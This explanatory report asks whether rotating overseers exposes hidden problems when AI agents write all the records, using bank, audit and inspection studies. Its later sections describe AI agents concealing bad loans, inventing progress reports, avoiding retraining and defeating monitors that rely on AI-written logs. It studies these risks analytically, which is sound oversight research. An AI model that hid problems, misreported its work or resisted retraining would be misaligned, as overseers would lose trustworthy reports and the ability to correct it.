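# Does rotating overseers still work when an AI-run organization produces all the records they see?

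## How rotation exposes hidden problems, and what AI-produced records change

Overseer rotation means replacing the person or team that reviews an organization, on a schedule or at random. Audit firms change the partner in charge of a client's accounts, banks move loan officers between groups of borrowers, and government agencies move examiners between the banks they supervise. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, list American, French, German and Italian laws that require audit partners to rotate. They add that the rating agencies Moody's and S&P began rotating their analysts under pressure from investors and regulators. In each case the hope is that a newcomer will find or report what a predecessor missed or hid.

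A reviewer here is anyone who examines an organization for someone else, such as a bank examiner, an auditor, or an outside evaluator of AI systems. Most of the evidence on rotation comes from organizations where people keep the records. In an AI-run organization, AI systems do most of the work and the record-keeping, whatever humans formally decide. The systems under review write its ledger entries, reports, messages, logs and summaries, which are called AI-produced records here. Any claim about how rotation would perform in such an organization is an inference from banks, auditors and inspectors, and it depends on which part of rotation made it effective in those settings.

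### One loan and its file

Suppose a loan officer visits a furniture maker's workshop, collects the accounts and recommends a $400,000 loan, which her bank makes. From then on she writes the loan's file, which contains a monthly risk rating, notes of conversations and a record of payments. A year later the furniture maker loses its largest customer, and she hears about it by phone. Payments still arrive on time, so nothing forces her to change the file. If she lowers the rating now, her superiors may ask why she recommended the loan.

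At the bank that Hertzberg and colleagues studied, a multinational's business in Argentina, the conflict was part of the job, because the same officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its prospects of repaying. The bank also produced a monthly computer rating from information that someone else could verify, such as cash flow and the value of collateral. The officer's own rating also drew on matters that nobody could check from a desk, such as whether the firm's managers were competent and honest. Economists call verifiable information "hard" and information that rests on a judgement others cannot check "soft".

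Hard information is safer, but only up to a point, because a number that can be verified may never have been checked. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied loans that a bank granted on hard information alone. Officers with incentives to lend in volume tried repeatedly to get applications over the cut-off, and the loans that took extra attempts defaulted more often.

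Some evidence about the furniture maker never passes through the officer. The signed contract and the statement from the firm's own bank are source documents, the original evidence of an event rather than a report about it. The firm is the lender's counterparty, the other side of the transaction, and it keeps its own record of what it owes. If an examiner writes to the firm to ask about the balance and the firm replies directly to the examiner, that reply is an external confirmation.

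### What a replacement changes

Now suppose the bank announces that a colleague will take over the furniture maker's loan in March. The officer may well lower the rating in February. Her successor did not recommend the loan, loses little by reporting its weakness and may gain some credit for spotting it. The bad news will probably come out anyway, and it will look worse for her if someone else reports it. This threat of a successor takes effect before the successor has read any records. In the Argentine data, officers' reports grew more accurate and contained more bad news when they expected rotation.

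The threat depends on whether management can verify the successor's effort. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) reports that successors put effort into the half-finished jobs they inherit if hard information lets management verify it. It also reports that when the information is soft, managers cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so officers shirk.

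Suppose instead that the officer keeps quiet. Her successor reads the same pages in March and notices that the last two sets of accounts came in late, or that a note from November records slower orders but the rating has not changed. The term "fresh eyes" refers to what a new reviewer notices in the same evidence because he has no habits, ties or earlier verdicts to defend. Fresh eyes also work against capture, a reviewer's drift towards serving the interests of the organization under review.

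The successor then drives to the workshop, sees half the machines standing idle and asks the foreman why. He would have learned this even if the file had shown no problems, because none of it came from the file. For someone who reviews a whole organization, the equivalent is independent access, the ability to get evidence that the organization did not write, select or pass on.

Hertzberg and colleagues quote a 1982 remark by the economist Bengt Holmström that rotation may provide "independent readings" of the circumstances in which people carry out their tasks. The phrase could mean either rereading the file or inspecting the workshop again. The difference hardly matters at an ordinary bank, because the new officer does both in his first weeks.

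Newcomers also know less. Bank Director's *Banks start fresh amid regulatory turnover* describes a 2026 survey in which 35% of bank leaders said the examiner on their most recent examination was inexperienced compared with previous years. Staff cuts and retirements caused much of the examiner turnover, but scheduled rotation causes the same loss of familiarity.

### Replacing the writer and replacing the reader

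A loan officer writes the file, and a bank examiner from the regulator reads it. "Rotation" can mean replacing either of them, and evidence about rotating one does not automatically apply to rotating the other.

Recent official debate in the United States has been about rotating the overseers who read records. After the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, recommended that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotate the case managers who handle large banks. The FDIC disagreed. The two other federal bank regulators already require rotation every five years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's inspector general asked for a formal rotation policy on similar grounds, which JD Supra's *CFPB limits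 examiner term limits to five years* lists as objectivity, cross-training, broader expertise and a lower risk of capture.

These are reasons to want a reader who will act on what the records already contain. GAO found that supervisors had identified numerous concerns at the two failed banks as early as 2018 without taking enforcement action. A new case manager with no friends in the bank's management might have pressed harder, but she would not have changed what the bank's staff wrote down.

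When the reader is the one who rotates, the threat of a successor also shifts to the reader. An examiner who expects to be replaced has a reason to read carefully and report what he finds, because the next examiner may find whatever he misses or leaves out. The bank's staff feel that pressure only indirectly, through closer reading of their records. Reader rotation is stronger than this suggests because examiners do not have to rely on the file. Federal law requires a full-scope, on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller ones. Examiners can question the people who wrote the records, and those people change as well.

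### A lender that AI agents run

A hypothetical lender has no loan officers. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little step-by-step direction, handle all 1,000 of its loans. They take applications, correspond with borrowers, record payments, rate the loans and write the monthly report. Twenty of the loans have concealed problems like the furniture maker's. Human reviewers rotate on a schedule and see only what the agents produce.

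Replacing these reviewers leaves the same writer producing the records, and replacing an AI agent may effectively do the same. If the lender retires the agent that rates loans and starts another copy of the same model, the copy will have the same training and, unless someone clears them, the same stored notes, so it seems more likely to repeat the earlier judgement than to expose it. A model from a different developer, working from source documents, would be more like a new loan officer, but what it could learn about the borrowers would still depend on what the earlier agents had kept.

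A reviewer may see records that agree with one another but are wrong, either because an agent deliberately hid a problem or because it made an honest error. An agent might renew a failing loan so that it never shows as overdue, and word the monthly report to match. Or it might misread the date on a property valuation, and the ledger, the rating, the summary and the answer to a reviewer's question would all repeat the mistake, because each draws on the one before.

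A record has integrity if nobody altered it later, is complete if nobody left anything out, and is true if it was correct when written. These properties are separate, so a log that no one can alter will still contain the misread date.

A new reader can find a hidden problem only if it left a trace, which is an inconsistency or omission in the records that a careful reader could notice, such as a repayment that predates the loan. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the 20 troubled loans left a trace. A reviewer who opens 50 files at random will open one troubled loan on average, and three times in four that loan's file will contain no trace. With more reviewers, the total found will approach five but cannot exceed it. The detection ceiling is the largest share of hidden problems that any number of reviewers can find from the same records, and in this example it is 25%.

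The remaining 15 loans require independent access, and each verb in the definition of that term rules out a weaker substitute. A summary of a borrower's accounts doesn't count if the agents wrote it. Phone calls with ten borrowers don't count if the agents chose the ten, even if the borrowers speak freely, because the agents have then selected the evidence. A bank statement, even a genuine one, doesn't count if it reaches the reviewer as a file from the agents, because they could have altered it.

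Ordinary human oversight of AI can easily fail to be a check, because overseers may rely on logs that the AI wrote. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary, and they give system logs as an example of what overseers might use. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and validation that justify its action. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, and a validator independent of the agent was clearly visible in four. The count covers only public descriptions, so some developers may have independent checks that they do not publish.

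### How much of the work AI systems do in late 2026

The lender is invented, but parts of its situation are real. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures about its own use of them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. According to a stock-market filing reported in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude also wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. The filing lists code review, evaluations and safety audits among Anthropic's growing uses of Claude,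 so AI now does some of the checking as well as the writing.

The change extends to ordinary business records. With AI, Anthropic's lawyers process more contracts and its accounts-payable staff more invoices, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and in March 2026 the working hours of its AI agents exceeded those of its human staff for the first time. The agents' hours measure running time, not useful work, according to a Russian news account, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). More relevant to reviewers is the same account's report that, in some teams, reading all the output of interactive sessions with Claude could take more than half the working week.

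People read only a small part of the records that AI agents produce. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Mint reports that about 50 cases a week reach a human, or one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

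None of this makes Anthropic an AI-run organization. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied the company from August to October and concluded that its researchers use the models mainly as assistants. Readers have to take more of that study on trust than usual, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful from the public version, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That is more access than most reviews get, but it would still not be independent wherever the employees themselves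 work from AI-produced records.

The businesses closest to being wholly AI-run are small. At HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff set up as an experiment, agents filled nearly every post, though Ratliff was joint chief executive. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how the agents invented progress reports that then stayed in their memory as fact. At a café that the start-up Andon Labs runs, an agent supervises stock, hiring and schedules while people make the coffee, according to Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution*. Neither business resembles a lender with 1,000 borrowers, and no large organization in these accounts is AI-run from end to end, so the question about rotation is partly about the future. But it also applies to organizations that are only partly AI-run, because someone who reviews a single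 department is in the same position as the lender's reviewers if AI systems write everything they read.

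## Why people report bad news before a successor arrives

The best evidence on the threat of a successor comes from the bank in Argentina. Hertzberg and colleagues obtained its internal records on 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers from December 1997 to December 2004. The figures here come from their April 2008 draft. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010 reports the same main findings without numbers.

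### A three-year rule at a bank in Argentina

The bank's credit policy recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. During the first two and a half years, an officer's relationship with a firm had less than a 5% chance of ending in any given month. A relationship that reached its 34th month had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. Officers knew when they had taken on each firm, so they could tell when a rotation was approaching.

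The rule also let the researchers separate the effects of rotation from the effects of a failing business. Banks often move a loan because it is in trouble, and this bank often passed firms in default to restructuring specialists, so comparing loans before and after any change of officer would confuse the two. The three-year date depended only on when the relationship had begun. Neither a firm's rating nor its officer's history of downgrades did much to predict which firms the bank reassigned when that date arrived.

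Each month the officer rated each firm from 1 (safest) to 5. She could use her discretion in choosing among 1, 2 and 3, but had to give a 4 or 5 to firms in default or foreclosure. To judge whether a rating was too kind, the researchers compared it with other banks' ratings of the same firm. These came from the Argentine central bank's public credit registry, which held the ratings that every lender gave to every borrower. The median firm in the sample borrowed from seven banks. If a firm's business worsened, the other banks' ratings would worsen too, so a change that appeared only in this bank's rating probably came from the officer.

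### Ratings that lost their meaning and regained it

A useful rating separates firms that will default from firms that won't. Across the sample, 10% of firms with a rating of 1 defaulted within a year, compared with 37% of those with a rating of 2. Hertzberg and colleagues measured how much of that gap remained after accounting for other banks' ratings, and how the remaining gap changed as the relationship continued.

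At the end of the first year, a rating of 2 meant a default risk about 20 percentage points higher than a rating of 1. By the end of the second year the difference had vanished, so a reader of the file could learn nothing about default risk from the officer's choice between the two. By the end of the third year, shortly before rotation, the difference was 28 points.

The ratings also became more optimistic than other banks' ratings during the first two years, and this bias disappeared in the third. The average correction was only 12% of a standard deviation, but it made the ratings much more predictive because the downgrades fell on firms that were more likely to default later.

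The threat of a successor explains these facts better than two alternatives do. One is that officers simply learned more about their firms over time. The ratings should then have improved steadily and stayed good, but they were at their worst after two years, and their predictive power fell again within six months of the rotation date. The other is that a new officer's arrival changed a firm's prospects. But the same pattern appeared among firms that kept their officer through the third year, so the possibility of rotation was enough to produce it.

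The most informative check used the bank's computer rating, which left no room for the officer's judgement. The rating's predictive power showed no pattern around the rotation date. Officers had to collect the inputs every month, which required regular contact with the firm, so Hertzberg and colleagues infer that officers had the bad news all along and withheld it. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because an officer can collect the accounts on schedule and still ask fewer awkward questions.

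The bank acted on the better information, and its lending responded more to officers' ratings in the year before rotation. It also lent more. Between five and two quarters before rotation, its lending to these firms rose by about 41% relative to other banks' lending to them. Officers' honesty about the weak firms seems to have made the bank more willing to lend to the rest.

These findings cover relationships that lasted at least 33 months at a bank where every officer was subject to the rotation rule. They don't show how officers would have behaved without rotation, or whether a two-year rule would have worked better. More frequent rotation would presumably have produced fewer stale ratings, but the bank also loses knowledge about the borrower each time the officer changes.

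### What bad news cost the officer

Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they inferred the bank's opinion of an officer from the number of firms she managed and those firms' total debt. Officers who downgraded a firm in their third year with it later managed about 15% fewer firms, but those who did so in their first six months, when they could not yet be blamed for the loan, suffered no measurable harm.

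Reporting bad news hurt a person's career, but having a successor expose it hurt more. The draft's introduction puts the penalty for exposure at two to four times the penalty for self-reporting, while its later section on careers puts it at four to five times. The coefficients give ratios from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the controls and on whether one counts firms or debt. "Two to four" is a fair summary, though it rests on few cases because successors rarely had anything left to expose. Downgrades were ten times as common in the six months before the rotation date as in the six months after it.

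When a successor raised a rating, the previous officer's career did not suffer, so the bank was not punishing officers merely because a colleague disagreed with them.

Officers in the oldest quarter of the group, who were over 38 in 2000, did not change their ratings as rotation approached, and downgrades did not significantly reduce the portfolios they later managed. Hertzberg and colleagues attribute both findings to reputation, because a bank that has watched someone for 15 years learns little from one more bad loan. They also warn that older officers may have handled different kinds of firms. If the reputation explanation is right, the threat of a successor works only while an officer's reputation can still suffer.

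Bad loans also hurt bankers' careers at other lenders. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017), in *Credit and Punishment*, tracked nearly 1,500 corporate bankers between 1994 and 2014 and found that a banker was more likely to leave her bank after a default, bankruptcy or rating downgrade in her portfolio.

### Why an officer hides a bad loan

Hertzberg and colleagues use a small model to explain why reporting trouble can hurt a loan officer, even though spotting it is part of her job. In the model, each officer is either high-skilled or low-skilled. Neither she nor the bank knows which, and both start out thinking the two are equally likely. She cares only about how likely the bank thinks she is to be high-skilled.

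Skill affects two parts of her work:

- **Making the loan.** If she is high-skilled, the borrower's prospects are good with probability p. If she is low-skilled, they are good with probability 1 − p.
- **Noticing trouble.** If the prospects are bad, she detects this with probability q if she is high-skilled and 1 − q if she is low-skilled.

Both p and q are above one half. An officer who detects trouble can report it with proof or report nothing, and reporting nothing looks the same whether or not she has seen trouble.

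Suppose she reports trouble as soon as she sees it. The bank learns that the loan was bad, which counts against her, and that she noticed, which counts in her favour. By Bayes' rule, its estimate that she is high-skilled becomes

(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)].

This is below one half exactly when p is greater than q. That means an honest report damages her if a bad loan reveals more about her skill than her alertness does. The career data suggest that this was usually the case in Argentina, since officers who reported bad news late in a relationship lost firms.

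The model runs for three periods, and a borrower's prospects may improve or worsen between the first and the second. An officer who keeps quiet in the first period may therefore find that the problem has gone away before anyone else knew of it. If it remains, reporting it later hurts her less, because a loan that was sound at the start may have gone bad through no fault of hers. Waiting was a realistic gamble at the bank, where fewer than half of the firms with a rating of 2 defaulted within two years.

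Under rotation, a new officer takes over in the third period and reports any trouble he finds, since he did not make the loan. His skill is unknown, so he has a 50% chance of finding trouble if there is any.

The following example applies the model to invented values, with p at 0.8, q at 0.65 and a 20% chance of a reversal. It assumes that the bank expects an officer who sees trouble in the second period to report it then.

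| What the bank observes | Its estimate that the first officer is high-skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports trouble in the first period | 32% |
| She reports trouble in the second period | 47% |
| She reports nothing, and no successor comes | 51% |
| She reports nothing, and her successor reports trouble | 20% |
| She reports nothing, and her successor finds nothing | 58% |

Without rotation, staying silent leaves her at 51% and reporting leaves her at 47%, so she hides the problem. With rotation, staying silent leaves her at either 20% or 58%. If the two are equally likely, the average is 39%, less than the 47% she gets by reporting. She therefore reports the problem in the second period, just before her successor arrives.

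This works only if the successor's bad news can be verified. A new officer gains from reporting problems early, because he looks alert and nobody can blame him if the loan fails later. If he didn't need proof, he would be tempted to invent problems with every loan he inherited. The bank would learn to ignore him, and his predecessor would have nothing to fear. In the Argentine data, new officers seldom downgraded firms, and their ratings around the rotation date predicted default as well as those of the officers they replaced. The bank evidently believed them, because their downgrades hurt their predecessors' careers.

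### How likely discovery has to be

A simpler calculation, which is not in the study, illustrates how an officer's choice depends on the successor's chance of finding the problem. Suppose the officer loses one unit of reputation by self-reporting and k units if a successor exposes the problem. If the successor will find it with probability d, the officer loses d × k units on average by hiding it. The officer therefore loses less by hiding the problem when d is below 1/k.

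If exposure harms an officer twice as much as self-reporting, the officer gains by hiding a problem whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 25%. The study's range of two to four therefore implies that successors must find between a quarter and a half of hidden problems to deter officers from hiding them.

Now suppose that one system writes all the records in the same way, and the successor reads nothing else. Without a second author's account for comparison, his chance of finding a hidden problem falls to 10%. That figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. The officer then loses between 0.2 and 0.4 units on average by hiding a problem, and still loses one by reporting it herself. Rotation continues on schedule, but she has no reason to report early. The fuller model gives the same result. With the values in the table,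 a 10% chance of discovery makes silence worth about 49% to her, slightly more than the 47% she gets from a report. The two options are equal when the chance of discovery is about 20%.

Harsher penalties could partly make up for a lower chance of detection. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that rotation might work better if a bank deliberately penalized officers whose problems a successor exposes. But if the successor has a 10% chance of finding the problem, the penalty would have to be more than ten times as severe as the consequences of self-reporting, and no penalty would be large enough if the successor had no chance of finding it.

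The 1/k rule leaves out several factors. The chance that a bad loan will recover makes hiding it more attractive, while the chance that it will default makes hiding it less attractive, since a default exposes the problem even without a successor. The rule also treats k as fixed, although the estimates come from problems that successors found. Those may have been unusually bad, in which case exposure of an ordinary problem would harm the officer less and the threshold would be higher. Officers may also overestimate the risk of getting caught, and some will report bad news because it is the honest thing to do.

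### Indian crop loans that defaulted more near rotation

Bhowal and colleagues studied a bank with almost the same rule and found that rotation made its loans worse. The bank, an Indian public-sector lender, moved its loan officers after about three years in a branch. The data cover more than 43,000 crop loans that 44 officers made at 14 rural branches between 2005 and 2012. The median loan was 30,000 rupees, or about $450.

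These loans left a successor very little to check. Farmers with less than two hectares of land kept no accounts and had no tax returns or public credit history, and the borrowers had no current or savings accounts at the bank. Each loan was due in a single payment after 12 months, so there were no missed instalments to give early warning of trouble. The officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest, what he planned to plant, and whether his relatives would help him in a bad year. Her successor could not tell whether she had looked into these things or guessed.

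An officer two years into the job could work out that any new loan would probably fall due after she had left. Loans she made from her 27th month on were more likely to default than her earlier ones, and the gap widened each month. The default rate was about 10 percentage points higher than for earlier loans in the final six months of her expected term, and about 22 points higher in the final month. Loans that passed from one officer to another had a default rate 42 to 48 points higher than those that stayed with one officer, depending on the controls.

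The baseline for those figures is very high. About 63% of all loans in the sample missed their due date, though many borrowers paid later, and the bank classed only 27% as non-performing.

Loan officers apparently put less effort into choosing borrowers when they expected a successor to collect the loans. Bhowal and colleagues studied loans that should have changed hands but didn't, because the bank was late in moving the officer. These loans still defaulted about 15 points more often than loans the officer had always expected to collect herself. She made and collected both kinds, so the difference can't be explained by a new officer's inexperience or the loss of a personal tie with the farmer. The evidence that incoming officers also neglected inherited loans is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge.

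One fact a successor could easily check was whether the farmer had defaulted on an earlier loan from the bank. As rotation approached, officers took more care over this and were less likely to lend to previous defaulters. In the same months, the same officers took less care over what their successors couldn't verify.

A rival explanation is that the bank promoted officers mostly by years of service, so a bad loan may have done little harm to an officer's career, whoever discovered it. That could account for some of the difference from Argentina. But it doesn't explain why officers avoided previous defaulters, which suggests they cared about at least some kinds of blame.

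### How the two results fit together

In the Argentine results, the officer's own rating, which drew on soft information, improved before rotation, while the rating built entirely from hard information did not change. These results don't quite fit the idea that rotation works with hard information and fails with soft information.

Whether an officer reports bad news before a successor arrives depends on whether the successor can prove the earlier judgement wrong. An Argentine officer's opinion of a firm's managers was soft information, but the firm also produced accounts, made interim payments and borrowed from other banks, so a successor who suspected trouble could find evidence to support his suspicion. The Indian successor could see that a farmer hadn't paid, but he couldn't show whether the cause was a careless officer or a poor harvest. In terms of the 1/k rule, his chance of exposing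 a lack of effort was close to zero.

The studies also measured different kinds of behaviour. Hertzberg and colleagues asked whether officers passed on bad news they already had, while Bhowal and colleagues asked how much effort officers put into finding things out. Rotation can improve reporting and reduce that effort at the same bank, because an officer who expects to leave soon has a reason to disclose what she knows but less reason to learn anything new.

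Even hard information helps only if someone compares it with its source. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) lists cases in which bank employees manipulated hard information, including by falsifying debt-to-income ratios in mortgages and rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

This is a particular problem with AI-produced records, which can be full of precise figures and still give a successor nothing to check. Suppose the file at the lender with no loan officers lists 40 machines at the furniture maker, with 38 running on 12 May. If the agents wrote that entry and the successor can see only what they wrote, he is in much the same position as the new officer in an Indian village, even though the entry looks like hard information.

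### Whether the threat would work on AI agents

Neither study involved AI, and the career mechanism doesn't transfer directly, because an AI agent that rates loans has no portfolio to lose or promotion to gain. The closest human comparison may be the older Argentine officers, who had little reputation at stake and did not change their ratings before rotation.

An agent may still face retraining or replacement, and some systems may act to avoid them. The threat would then depend on how the operator, the company that runs the agents, responds to bad news. If the operator retrains an agent whenever a bad loan comes to light, whether the agent disclosed it or a successor found it, exposure is no worse for the agent than disclosure, so k equals one. An agent that wanted to avoid retraining would then do better to hide any problem that wasn't certain to come out. To give agents the incentive the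 Argentine officers had, the operator would need to treat disclosed problems much more leniently than hidden ones.

The threat could also work without the agent fearing anything, because training can instill a habit of disclosure beforehand. This, too, works only if concealment is caught often enough. For example, a training process might deduct one point when an agent discloses a bad loan and four points when a checker catches it hiding one. If checkers catch ten of every 100 hidden loans, the agent would lose 40 points for hiding 100 loans and 100 points for disclosing them, so training would favor concealment despite the larger penalty for being caught.

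An operator can choose to deduct nothing when an agent discloses a bad loan, whereas a bank can't easily stop thinking less of an officer who made one. Even a small chance of discovery would then favour honesty. But an operator also wants its agents to make good loans. If it rewards them for loans that perform well, disclosing a bad one will reduce their reward, and the conflict between managing a loan and reporting on it returns.

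A successor must also be willing to report bad news. A new loan officer gets credit for finding problems, but another copy of the same AI model gets none unless its operator gives it credit. Also, no threat can make an agent disclose a mistake it hasn't noticed.

### Whether it works on the reviewers

Human reviewers do have careers. A bank examiner who has called a lender sound for three years is in a similar position to a loan officer with an old loan, because if he reports a serious problem, people will ask why he didn't report it sooner. A coming successor gives both of them a reason to report it.

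The prospect of a successor gives a reviewer reason to report a problem only if the successor could find it. Of the 20 troubled loans at the AI-run lender, five had left a trace in the records. A reviewer who ignores one of those traces runs a real risk that the next reviewer will notice it. He runs no such risk with the other 15 if every later reviewer reads the same records.

He doesn't know about those 15 loans, so he isn't hiding them. He still decides whether to look further, and in that respect his position resembles that of the Indian officers. Telephoning borrowers takes time and may annoy the lender, and if his successor won't call them either, nobody will ever show that he should have. But if he knows she will call 30 borrowers of her own choosing in her first month, he has a good reason to call some himself before she arrives.

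## What a new reviewer can find in the same records

Several studies measure how much a new reviewer finds that a familiar one overlooked or let pass. In all of them, the new reviewer could also inspect the premises, question staff or request documents, so none tests what a new reviewer can find from a fixed set of records alone. They are better read as estimates of how much familiarity weakens a review when both reviewers have the same access.

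### New inspectors in kitchens and factories

In *A Tale of Repetition*, a study of Florida restaurant inspections, Jin and Lee (2018) found that new inspectors reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit. Because some inspectors are stricter than others, the comparison controlled for differences between them. Jin and Lee think the gap is probably because inspectors are more attentive on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones.

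The effect was smaller in factories. Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditing companies to check whether suppliers follow codes of conduct covering matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for the fact that violations tend to fall from one audit to the next. An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. If someone on the team had audited the factory before, the expected number was 6.2, or 4% fewer. The auditing company chose its teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to factories that were improving anyway.

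Audits recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for them than when the brand did, a difference twice as large as the effect of familiarity. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two courses roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. Teams that had worked longer at the auditing company also recorded more violations, though the gain shrank as service lengthened. This evidence suggests that the best reviewer is new to the factory but experienced in auditing. Rotation can provide such reviewers only if the agency has experienced people to rotate.

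Neither study clearly shows whether familiar inspectors missed violations or saw them and let them pass. Both studies also concern evidence that is mostly in plain view. A more attentive inspector who walks down the corridor will find a blocked fire exit. If the factory instead sent a written description of its exits, extra attention would help only if the description contradicted itself or left something out.

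### New audit partners

The lead partner on a company's audit directs the work and is responsible for the audit opinion. Partner rotation replaces that person but keeps the same audit firm and its methods. American rules require this rotation after five years when the company is listed.

Some of the best evidence for rotation comes from China, where researchers could see the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, used these corrections to measure quality and found better audits in the years immediately before and after a mandatory change of partner. Any improvement before the change can't come from a new partner's reading of the records, because the new partner hasn't started. It looks more like the outgoing partner, himself a reviewer, took more care because a successor was coming.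 The improvement afterwards could come from a fresh reading, but the new partner could also ask the company for documents that his predecessor had never requested.

The size of the effect is less clear. Accounting and Business' *quality audit* (2018), a magazine article about the research, reports that auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases immediately before or after a rotation. Without the rate for other years, that figure doesn't show how much rotation added. An auditor who owes something to his predecessor also has less reason to embarrass him, and CUHK Business School cites close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors in China as a reason to doubt rotation.

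A much larger study in the United States found little benefit. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator, on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them mandatory. The study examined many indicators of audit quality, including unusual accounting accruals, restatements (corrections to accounts already published) and the regulator's inspection findings. For the average client, these did not vary with the partner's tenure, except that companies were more likely to announce a restatement in the two years after a new partner arrived.

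That exception is close to what we would expect from a new reviewer, because a restatement soon after a handover will often concern accounts that the previous partner approved. A small sample is unlikely to explain the absence of other effects, since the tests could have detected a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year of tenure. The journal version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, again reports little support for a fresh-look benefit. It is based on 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

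Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for an audit to deteriorate much, at least under American oversight. If so, a new partner would find little that the previous one had missed. Audit firms also ease the handover. At large clients the incoming partner shadows the outgoing one beforehand, which saves time but means that he learns his predecessor's view of the company before he forms his own. At smaller clients the new partner works longer hours in the first year, usually for a lower fee.

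A company was more likely to announce a restatement in the new team's first year if the lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work had left together. Gipper and colleagues caution that such changes may be a response to trouble at the client.

Long service can also make a reviewer more demanding. Bhat, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning*, studied American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with assets of up to $100 billion from 2006 to 2019. The allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad, rose with the audit partner's tenure, particularly at small companies and at publicly traded ones. Bhat and colleagues interpret this as scrutiny that grows as the partner learns the client. A larger allowance isn't always more accurate, so the interpretation could be wrong. But estimating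 loan losses takes specialized judgement, and a partner in her first year may not know enough to challenge the bank's estimate.

The Chinese and American results may both be right, since they measure different things. The Chinese study counted corrections that auditors made, while most of the American indicators describe the finished accounts or audit. Together they suggest that a new partner sometimes finds an old error, but too rarely to change the average audit much where other checks are strong.

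### When a different verdict is a discovery

A new reviewer who disagrees with a predecessor may have found something the predecessor missed, or may be a harsher judge. American bank supervision offers a way to distinguish these explanations, because banks do not choose when their supervisors change.

Many state-chartered banks alternate between a state supervisor and a federal one every 12 or 18 months. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often. Their lower ratings seem to have reflected real information about the banks, not just harshness. Banks reported more delinquent loans and lower profits under federal supervision, and state supervisors did not systematically reverse the federal downgrades when their turn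 came. States with more lenient supervisors also had higher rates of bank failure.

The state supervisors may have had the same information, since both kinds of supervisor carry out on-site examinations. Banks pay assessment fees only to the state supervisor, and the gap between state and federal downgrades was larger at bigger banks, which pay more. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence of regulatory capture. If they are right, part of the federal supervisors' advantage was that they were more willing to act on facts that both could see. Some changes in the banks' reports began before the federal examiners arrived, which Agarwal and colleagues call "window dressing". A scheduled change of reviewer can therefore alter the records before the new reviewer sees them.

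Individual examiners disagree as well. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied examiners who rotate among the banks in a state or region regardless of how sound each bank is. Some examiners were predictably tougher than others, so ratings did not depend only on the banks. Ratings run from 1, the best, to 5. Because of who examined it, a healthy bank that would otherwise have received a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of receiving an unsatisfactory 3 or worse, and a 5% chance of an undeserved 1. When the examiner's severity alone made a rating one point worse, the bank raised its capital ratio by 24% of the median bank's level and slowed its lending.

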